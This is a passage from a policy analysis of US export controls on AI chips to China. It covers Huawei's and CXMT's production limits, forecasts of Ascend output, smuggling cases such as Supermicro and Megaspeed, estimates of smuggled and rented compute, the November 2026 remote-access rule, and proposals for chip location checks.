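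At the yields above, 5,000 wafers a month would supply the processors for about 1.5 million Ascend 950s a year. SMIC could produce that many wafers even on the lowest estimate, if it gave AI priority over phones. The disagreement therefore matters less for AI chips, because the shortage is in memory rather than processors.

### The shortage of memory

Beijing seems to agree. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

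China's main hope is CXMT, a memory maker founded in Hefei in 2016. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that the company began with patents and 2.8 terabytes of documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German firm. It then hired engineers from Qimonda, Micron and South Korea who knew which designs to keep and how to mass-produce them. Hefei's investment funds covered its losses for almost a decade. CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary computer memory.

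HBM is much harder to make. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's memory chips are good enough for HBM and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, so only about 25% of the chips end up in working HBM. The thin chips crack, warp and overheat when stacked eight high, and newer types of HBM need 12 or more layers.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to make ordinary memory instead of HBM. During the worldwide memory shortage of 2026, a wafer of ordinary memory has brought in more profit than a wafer of HBM and provided more than three times as much storage. At the end of 2025, CXMT was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM, and its plans for the money from its stock-market listing do not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, partly because they expect the government to insist on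 it. So the export controls are only one cause of the Chinese HBM shortage. Another is CXMT's preference for more profitable memory, which is the cause Beijing can fix most quickly.

Chinese companies had made small but real progress on HBM by late 2026. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a fairly recent type. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes a Huawei design with twice as many data connections in a given area as chips now in mass production, though the design is still far from production. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 25 November 2026) says that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own without naming the supplier. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) says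 that Huawei was reportedly telling some customers earlier that month to find their own HBM.

Prices support the same conclusion without relying on a model of Chinese factories. By September Huawei had raised the price of its Ascend 950DT, the version with fast memory, to more than $37,000, up 20% to 50% in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price the B300 offers 6.3 times as much, if it still costs $40,000. Some of the increase comes from the worldwide shortage, which would have raised memory prices in China even without export controls.

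### How much Huawei can make

Published forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output range from a quarter of a million chips to more than five million. Epoch AI's 2026 study is the most detailed. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), gives a middle case and a deliberately generous one. The percentages for Patel and colleagues come from converting their chip counts to H100-equivalents at the 910C's rated speed and comparing the result with Epoch AI's figure of 23 million for Nvidia.

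| Forecast for 2026 | Ascend chips | Share of Nvidia's computing power | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, all processors used | Over 5 million | About 17% | No shortage |
| McGuire, generous case | 2 million | 4% | Not modeled separately |
| Epoch AI, all sources | 1.5 million | Under 4% | Chinese, stockpiled, smuggled and slower types |
| McGuire, middle case | 1 million | Under 3% | Not modeled separately |
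| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 | About 1% | About 2 million stacks from CXMT |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | About 0.5% | CXMT and a smaller maker, XMC |

Most of the disagreement disappears when the forecasts use the same assumption about memory. SemiAnalysis's figure of five million is the number of chips Huawei could make with SMIC's processors if HBM were unlimited. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI give similar forecasts for production with only Chinese HBM. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI took its forecast of CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis. But even five million chips would have given Huawei only about a sixth of Nvidia's output of computing power, because each Nvidia chip is much more powerful.

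In McGuire's generous case, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025 and four million in 2027, but its computing power still falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The share falls because Nvidia's chips improve faster and Nvidia also sells more of them. McGuire argues for keeping the controls, but the assumptions in this case favor Huawei and so work against his argument. The figure of 800,000 chips for 2025 also matches current estimates from Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis.

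Huawei designed a version of its new chip, the 950PR, around slower memory than HBM. SemiAnalysis had been too pessimistic about this option. In 2025 it dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, and expected Huawei's production to fall in 2026 unless more foreign HBM arrived. A language model first processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which takes a lot of memory traffic. The 950PR is for the first stage, and Epoch AI thinks it makes up half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with leftover or smuggled foreign memory, a supply that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. (Many of the processors in the earlier chips were also foreign, made by TSMC for Huawei's intermediaries.) Only about 240,000 chips would contain Chinese HBM.

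Epoch AI's total for Huawei, 880,000 H100-equivalents, is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. If Chinese developers could use only Huawei's chips and American developers only Nvidia's, this 25-fold gap would mean a 14-month lag in the simple model. The real gap is smaller. Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production, so including other Chinese chip designers would raise the domestic total to nearly 5% of Nvidia's. China also has a large stock of older Nvidia chips and access to more.

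### The roadmap to 2030

Huawei has announced a new Ascend chip for every year until 2030 and plans to double performance with each of the next two generations. SMIC cannot supply much of that improvement because its next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, and TSMC's best will still fit twice as many. So Huawei will have to put more silicon into each package, which makes every assembly mistake more expensive. Epoch AI expects the best Nvidia chip to be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027, up from about seven times in 2026, and expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind.

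More memory would only partly close Huawei's gap with Nvidia, because Nvidia gets more computing out of each gigabyte. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so its total computing power is about 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much HBM, but its chips should do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, leaving it with about 100 times Huawei's computing power. The gap is smaller for work that depends on moving data, where Huawei's share rises from 1.4% to 3.2%. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's computing power.

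These forecasts are most uncertain towards the end of the decade. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up to 20 times its 2026 output. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028, but at least about half of Nvidia's 2026 production. It would be enough to train and run very capable models, even if American models were better.

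Huawei's boldest plan is to avoid the need for finer lithography by stacking one layer of processor circuits on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of larger transistors can hold as many per square millimeter as one layer of smaller ones. Huawei used the method in a 2026 phone chip and reports 54% more transistors in the same area and 41% less power. Stacking AI chips is much harder because they are bigger and hotter. With the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of all stacks of two phone chips would work, but only about 1% of stacks of two 800-square-millimeter chips would. Huawei does not plan to use the method in its Ascend AI chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack much finer circuits.

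LogicFolding exposes a weakness in the controls, which depend on chipmakers continuing to use the same methods. Epoch AI lists eight kinds of tool needed for stacking, and five of them are not under export control, including the Austrian and Dutch machines that bond the layers together. The Dutch company Besi, a leading maker of such machines, earned 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

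China could also build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had a working prototype in Shenzhen, which had not yet made any usable chips. The government's target for usable chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI expects nothing useful until after 2030. ASML needed almost two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, though China already knows that the technology works.

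### Bigger clusters, cheap power and Chinese-trained models

Huawei makes up for weak chips partly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs with fast optical links, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips. On paper, the Huawei system does nearly twice as much arithmetic as a rack of Nvidia's B200s, though SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it used about four times the power. The next version, planned for the end of 2026, connects 8,192 chips. At that size, Huawei can no longer link every chip to every other at full speed, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work close together. Building larger systems also doesn't increase the total number of chips, and all 320,000 of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill only 39 of these systems.

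China can supply the extra power. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, where new power plants typically wait about five years for a connection to the grid, according to Akimitsu. But electricity is a small part of the cost. A chip that draws one kilowatt for four years uses about 35,000 kilowatt-hours, which at six cents each costs $2,100, less than 6% of the price of a $37,000 Ascend. Abundant power lets China use inefficient chips without delay. It would become a serious advantage if China had so many chips that electricity limited how many it could run, as American companies already do.

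Software has been a bigger obstacle. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western chips. Developers complained that Huawei's programming tools were unstable and badly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. The tools should improve as more developers use them, and Chinese laboratories have a strong reason to report faults and share fixes.

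Z.ai's GLM-5, released in February 2026, is the model that people most often cite as proof that China no longer needs Nvidia. Many reports describe it as trained entirely on Huawei chips, although Z.ai's launch announcement mentioned only running it on Chinese chips. GLM-5 uses 40 billion parameters for each token and trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If Ascend 910Cs reached 30% of their rated speed, 10,000 of them could do this in five weeks. Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, so it could easily supply several such runs. If the reports are right, GLM-5 is good evidence that Ascend chips and their software now work well enough to train a strong model. But we could infer little from it about whether China has enough chips to run the experiments needed before such a run or to serve millions of customers.

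## How restricted chips and rented computing still reach Chinese companies

Chinese developers do not have to rely on Huawei's chips alone. They have bought Nvidia chips legally, smugglers have brought in more, and developers can rent others in foreign data centers. The third premise of the case for controls is that the restricting side can keep most of the supply from its rival. Whether this holds for computing power depends on whether the leak is compared with the world's total or China's. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had taken roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power to China by the end of 2025, which was about a third of all the computing power in China.

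### Chips designed to fit under the threshold

The 2022 rule covered only chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia therefore kept the A100's computing speed but slowed its links to other chips to 400 gigabytes a second, below the rule's limit of 600, and sold the result in China as the A800. It made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. The slower links hardly matter to a customer who runs a small model on one chip. They slow large training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but DeepSeek's engineers made up much of the lost time through careful programming.

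The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a year to respond. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed from the test and added performance density, so that a manufacturer could not escape the controls by dividing one powerful chip into several weaker ones. Nvidia's next design, the H20, had a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density.

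The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it moves data in and out of memory about a fifth faster. Chinese companies imported nearly $18 billion worth of H20s before the license requirement of April 2025. Epoch AI counts these as about 220,000 H100-equivalents based on arithmetic speed, which implies nearly 1.5 million chips. In memory speed, they matched more than 1.7 million H100s. Memory speed largely determines how fast a language model can write its answers, so the H20s were much more useful to Chinese companies for serving customers than the 220,000 figure suggests.

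BIS seems to have learned from this. Its January 2026 rule, which opened the way for the H200, limits case-by-case review to chips that score under 21,000 TPP and have less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The H200 scores about 15,800 TPP, so Nvidia could still design a qualifying chip with about a third more processing power.

### Buying before a rule takes effect

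In December 2024, Samsung shipped millions of memory stacks to China during the month's notice BIS gave before restricting them. Giving that notice was a serious mistake, and one BIS has sometimes avoided. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, $4 billion of it for delivery in 2024. The October 2023 rule was supposed to give sellers 30 days to comply, but BIS told Nvidia to comply at once, months before most of those chips were due.

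The AI Diffusion Rule gave buyers much longer, from January to 15 May 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia jumped that spring and suggests that companies from China and elsewhere in Asia may have been stockpiling there. Shipments had also soared in December 2023, shortly after BIS tightened the chip rules. However, trade statistics do not show who the final user is, and Malaysia was building many data centers of its own.

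A letter to the manufacturer can take effect on the day it arrives, which leaves buyers no time to stockpile. BIS used one to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. But the seller gets no time to adjust either, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and materials it could no longer use. Acting without warning is also hard to combine with public consultation, or with asking allies to pass matching rules.

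### Processors made for a hidden customer

TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020, when BIS extended American law to foreign factories that use American technology. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a processor that TSMC had made. TSMC had already stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the processor's design. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

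Government officials told CSIS that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these processors. SemiAnalysis put the number at 2.9 million. Each Huawei Ascend 910C uses two, so two million would be enough for a million chips. If three quarters survived assembly, the rate CSIS reported, Huawei would have had 750,000 working chips, equivalent to about 600,000 H100s. That is nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggled Nvidia chips. Huawei also needed foreign memory to finish the Ascend chips.

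The deception worked because a chip factory builds whatever layout the customer sends and has to take the customer's word for who will use it. Under a change BIS made in January 2025, a factory must treat any chip made with a process of about 16 nanometers or smaller as a restricted AI chip unless there is specific evidence to the contrary, which includes BIS's approval of the designer or an approved packaging company's confirmation that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule of November 2026 removes some of these exceptions, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, as Morrison Foerster explains. This check should be much easier to enforce than border controls, since only a few factories in the world can make the chips and each can count the transistors in a design.

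### The Supermicro case

Smuggling complete servers takes no skill in chip design. A manufacturer puts Nvidia chips into a server and sells it to a cloud company in Southeast Asia, where the sale may be legal. The buyer or a broker then sends the server on to China.

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people over the alleged diversion to China of servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian manufacturer. They were its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the indictment, $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a company that could not have stored or used so many, and brokers diverted most of them to China. Epoch AI points out that the prosecutors gave a specific figure only for April and May 2025, when they say servers worth $510 million reached China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three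 on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the defendants also allegedly deceived American inspectors with "dummy" servers, replicas that stood in for machines already in China.

One defendant, Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea establishes that there was a smuggling scheme, but it does not prove the $2.5 billion figure or anyone else's guilt. Liaw denies the charges and is awaiting trial, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

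In August, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly forging documents to hide exports of AI servers to China. They include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

On 8 December 2026, American prosecutors added a Chinese citizen, Shuwei Shao, to the Supermicro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses Shao of using his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and for customers in China, some of whom allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. Shao and Chang are fugitives. According to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026),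 this appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, and the charges do not accuse Nvidia of direct involvement.

### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed came under suspicion because it had imported more Nvidia chips than were listed at its sites. The company imported at least 136,000 between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia inspected the sites, it listed servers with about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, but it does not show that they went to China.

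Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had since checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips were there. Bloomberg later reported, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), that Nvidia had told Washington it visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Bloomberg also cited Malaysian trade records that show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips in November 2025. Nvidia says it had banned all sales to the company that June and later supplied only parts and replacements, with the Commerce Department's permission.

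Megaspeed denies smuggling and says that six months of inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers (statement reproduced in China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Nvidia has called the claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked".

The governments have been more cautious. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Commerce agents visited the company with Singaporean police in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore had opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server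 purchases. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that investigations continue, and that Singapore's police found no offence by the company's former chief executive, Alice Huang, but gave her a warning and barred her from returning. The December indictment charges three people and not the company, and no court has yet found that Megaspeed diverted anything.

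Even if the allegations are false, the case shows how hard it is to establish where chips have gone. The agency began investigating in 2024, with help from the manufacturer and a foreign police force, and two years later it had still not said publicly where the 50,000 chips were.

### Estimating what nobody declares

Smugglers do not report their sales, so any total has to come from the cases that journalists and investigators have found. Epoch AI counts chips that left the lawful supply chain, which it calls diversion, and separately estimates how many were for sale in China.

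The diversion count starts with a table of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for half of that and Megaspeed for another 39%. Epoch AI then makes two adjustments in opposite directions. It lowers the total because some allegations may be wrong or some chips may never have arrived, and in Megaspeed's case it allows for the possibility that none did. Then it raises the total to include smuggling that nobody has noticed:

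smuggled chips = (alleged chips × share that arrived) / share of smuggling detected

If 150,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents reached China, and investigators and journalists detected a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be 600,000. With the same 150,000, it would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10% and less than 190,000 at 80%. The estimate depends mostly on the detection rate, for which there is almost no direct evidence. Epoch AI drew on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud for its central figure of 25%.

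Epoch AI estimates resales of banned chips by multiplying the number of sellers by a range of yearly sales per seller, from about 200 chips to 12,000. Reporters for The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 sellers in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One seller described a single order for 2,000 chips, while many others sold a few dozen a month. If 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips a year, the total would be 120,000. Some companies arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI guesses that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through resellers, which would raise the estimate of all smuggled chips to about 146,000.

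Epoch AI accounts for the uncertainty in every input with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each input from its plausible range and calculates the total. The median estimate through the end of 2025 is 530,000 H100-equivalents based on diversion and 700,000 based on resale. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Smuggling at the combined median would shorten China's lag by about two months under the simple lag formula.

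Two earlier estimates give similar numbers of chips. In a 2025 report for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist developed the method of counting sellers. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria then extended their 2024 figure through 2025. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips through 2025 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | No estimate | No estimate |
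| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents is nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's. About half of the difference comes from counting more chips, and the rest from assuming that smugglers moved newer ones. Some evidence supports that assumption. The Financial Times found that Nvidia's B200 was the most popular banned chip in China in mid-2025, when sellers moved over $1 billion worth of AI chips in about three months.

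The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adopted much of the CNAS method. Epoch AI's two counts may also overlap, since some of the Supermicro servers on sale in China may be the ones in the indictment. Averaging the two counts narrows the range, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent.

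Epoch AI's total may count some chips twice. It treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases, but in the December indictment prosecutors say that the same people served both. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were already in the Supermicro figure, the total of alleged cases would fall from 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000. A complete overlap is unlikely, because reporters had traced Megaspeed's chips to Nvidia and to another server company, Aivres.

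Customs records provide evidence that does not depend on sellers or indictments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to mislead Malaysian officials about where a server is going, but much less reason to lie to Chinese officials, because selling banned American chips is legal in China. At the prices and mix of chips in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. It would buy fewer if Chinese customs recorded black-market prices, which can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's.

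Other things can cause such a gap. If a server travels through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record Hong Kong as the destination while China still records Malaysia as the origin. Some of the servers may also have no AI chips in them. But the comparison misses anything that smugglers mislabeled on arrival in China or sent through another country. It makes large-scale smuggling through Malaysia more credible, but it is weak evidence of the total amount smuggled.

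The black-market premium is itself evidence that the control has some effect, since American companies do not have to pay it.

### Renting chips abroad

These estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies use outside China. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data, trained AI models on Nvidia chips in data centers there, and planned to take the models home. Fortune (2025), relaying The Wall Street Journal's account, says Malaysia's trade ministry was looking into the case. The chips could stay in Malaysia because data and trained models are easy to carry across a border.

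Renting computing power to Chinese companies was generally legal until November 2026, because BIS treated it as a service outside its rules. A seller needed a license to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but usually not to a Malaysian company that rented them to the same subsidiary.

Companies that rent chips instead of smuggling them pay no black-market premium, get the manufacturer's support and can use the newest chips. Renting abroad is better suited to training, which can take place anywhere. A company that serves users in China from abroad has to deal with slower responses and China's rules on exporting personal data. Renters can also lose access if the provider ends the contract, a risk that buyers of smuggled chips don't face.

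It is very uncertain how much computing power Chinese companies rent, because nothing passes through customs, the contracts are private, and a Chinese company can sign through a foreign subsidiary. The distribution of the world's chips gives a sense of how much renting could matter. According to Epoch AI, about 18% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up outside the United States and China, nearly twice China's own share. If Chinese companies rented a twentieth of that, they would add the equivalent of 9% of the compute inside China. Renting a third would add 60%. They may also rent compute in the United States.

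If the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites were the same mix as the missing ones, they were equivalent to about 190,000 H100s. Had Chinese companies rented all of them, Megaspeed alone would have added about a tenth to China's compute, even with no chips diverted.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security moved to close this route on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires sellers to get a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will use them to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. If a data center takes on such customers only later, its operator must get the license.

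The test is where the customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting computing power through a subsidiary in Singapore. The same test covers companies from Macau and the other countries under American arms embargoes.

The threshold is 12 million TPP, added up over all the chips involved. An H100 scores about 15,800, so this is

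12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

or about three of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks of B300s. It would take a customer with 760 H100s about five months to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, which used 2.8 million hours on chips with the same arithmetic speed. The rule thus leaves room for a small company or a university group, but not for training a leading model in a reasonable time.

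The threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A Chinese company could presumably rent 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites. They would be little use for one big training run, because the chips must constantly exchange results, but they would work well for answering customers' questions, which each site can do separately. The rule therefore restricts training more than deployment.

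It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", programs that choose which products or videos to show someone. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat. But they can run on the same chips as language models, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, build both. To enforce the exemption, a data center would have to know what its customers' programs were doing, and most customers would refuse to show it.

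The rule also targets smuggling by requiring sellers to get a license before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. Washington dropped its worldwide licensing plan in 2025, partly because allies objected, but has now returned to licensing by country where it suspects the most smuggling.

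Data centers that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license, until about 17 February 2027, or they "face future export restrictions". In that time, their Chinese customers can hurry to finish training runs and keep the models. The timetable also looks unrealistic, because BIS itself may take 90 days to decide on an application, so a data center that applied in December might not have an answer by the deadline. The threat of export restrictions also matters less to a data center company that has already bought all the chips it wants.

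### Who will enforce it

BIS is small for this job. Its budget was about $191 million in fiscal year 2025, and the servers in the Supermicro indictment were worth 13 times as much. CNAS found in 2025 that one BIS export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The new rule will add license applications from five more countries and from data centers around the world, and the licensing decisions will depend on who ultimately owns companies that may be trying to hide their ownership.

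The standing of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is also in question. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Attention from the White House could bring BIS more resources, but BIS will have to apply a rule that others wrote. The rule also took effect before the public could comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies.

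Prosecutions have increased. The Departments of Commerce and Justice count 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and an eighteen-fold rise in fines across all export control cases compared with the Biden years. These figures measure effort better than success, since more cases could mean more smuggling, better detection or both. Arrests are also hard to make abroad, and US authorities can reach only one of the three men in the December indictment, the American co-founder.

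Manufacturers could do more of the checking. Oreskovic reports that Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia at the time of the alleged diversions, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that they were hard to control because they probably came from the company's "customer's customer's customer". Cold War manufacturers had the same difficulty with repeated resale, but a modern chip, unlike a 1980s milling machine, can help to prove where it is.

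#### Chips that report their location

One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometers away by cable and cannot be in China. A smuggler can slow the reply, but this only makes the chip seem further away. To make it seem nearer, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's key or keep the chip near Singapore.

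A dummy server would fail this test because it has no key to sign with. Inspectors could then visit the few sites that stopped responding instead of choosing among thousands, though a legitimate owner may also have reasons to keep a computer off the internet. The method would not recover missing chips or affect the hundreds of thousands already in China, and it would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that are in their authorized locations.

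The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check and sellers to report signs of diversion. It had not become law by the start of 2026, and it will lapse if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027. Nvidia has built software that can estimate a chip's location, but customers choose whether to install it. The company opposes mandatory controls inside its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them and that foreign customers would stop trusting its products. Chinese regulators gave the second concern some support in July 2025, when they summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a hidden means of tracking it or shutting it down. A location check does not have to include a means of shutting a chip down, but wary customers may still suspect that it does.

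#### Where the next leaks are likely

Smugglers can move to countries where sellers still don't need a license. A server company that can no longer sell freely to a buyer in Malaysia may find a buyer in India, and BIS will need time to notice the shift and extend the license requirement there. Smugglers could also exploit the exemption for American-owned companies by using a front company with an American parent. The alleged conspirators in the Supermicro case included an American citizen who had helped found the company.

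The headquarters test will probably cause more trouble than the list of countries. Some Chinese founders have already moved their companies to Singapore for commercial reasons, and a company that is actually run from there falls outside the test even if most of its engineers and customers are Chinese. BIS tells data centers to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but people in China can benefit from a model without owning any of the company that trained it. A Singaporean startup could rent the chips, train a model and publish the weights for anyone in China to download.

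## How far Chinese AI has been slowed

We can't know exactly how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI, because we can't observe how it would have developed if China could buy any chip it wanted. Comparing the years before and after the controls helps little, because nearly the whole race to build chatbots has taken place under them. BIS issued its first rule on advanced chips on 7 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

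Other countries are an imperfect comparison group for China. The French company Mistral could buy any Nvidia chip it could afford, but its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 135 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, while DeepSeek's R1, released four months earlier, scored 139. A company can evidently fall behind without a chip ban, so China's lag alone doesn't show whether the controls slowed it. Better evidence has to come from how many chips China has, how good its models are and how its companies behave.

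### How much compute China has

Aqib Zakaria's two-part ChinaTalk study from spring 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, adds up the chips that Chinese companies had obtained by every known route. It estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
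| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

Rented chips are the largest item and the least certain. Zakaria started from known projects, such as a cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered projects. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such a long distance. That seems wrong, because the chips need to be near only one another, and Chinese engineers have reportedly already trained models in Malaysia.

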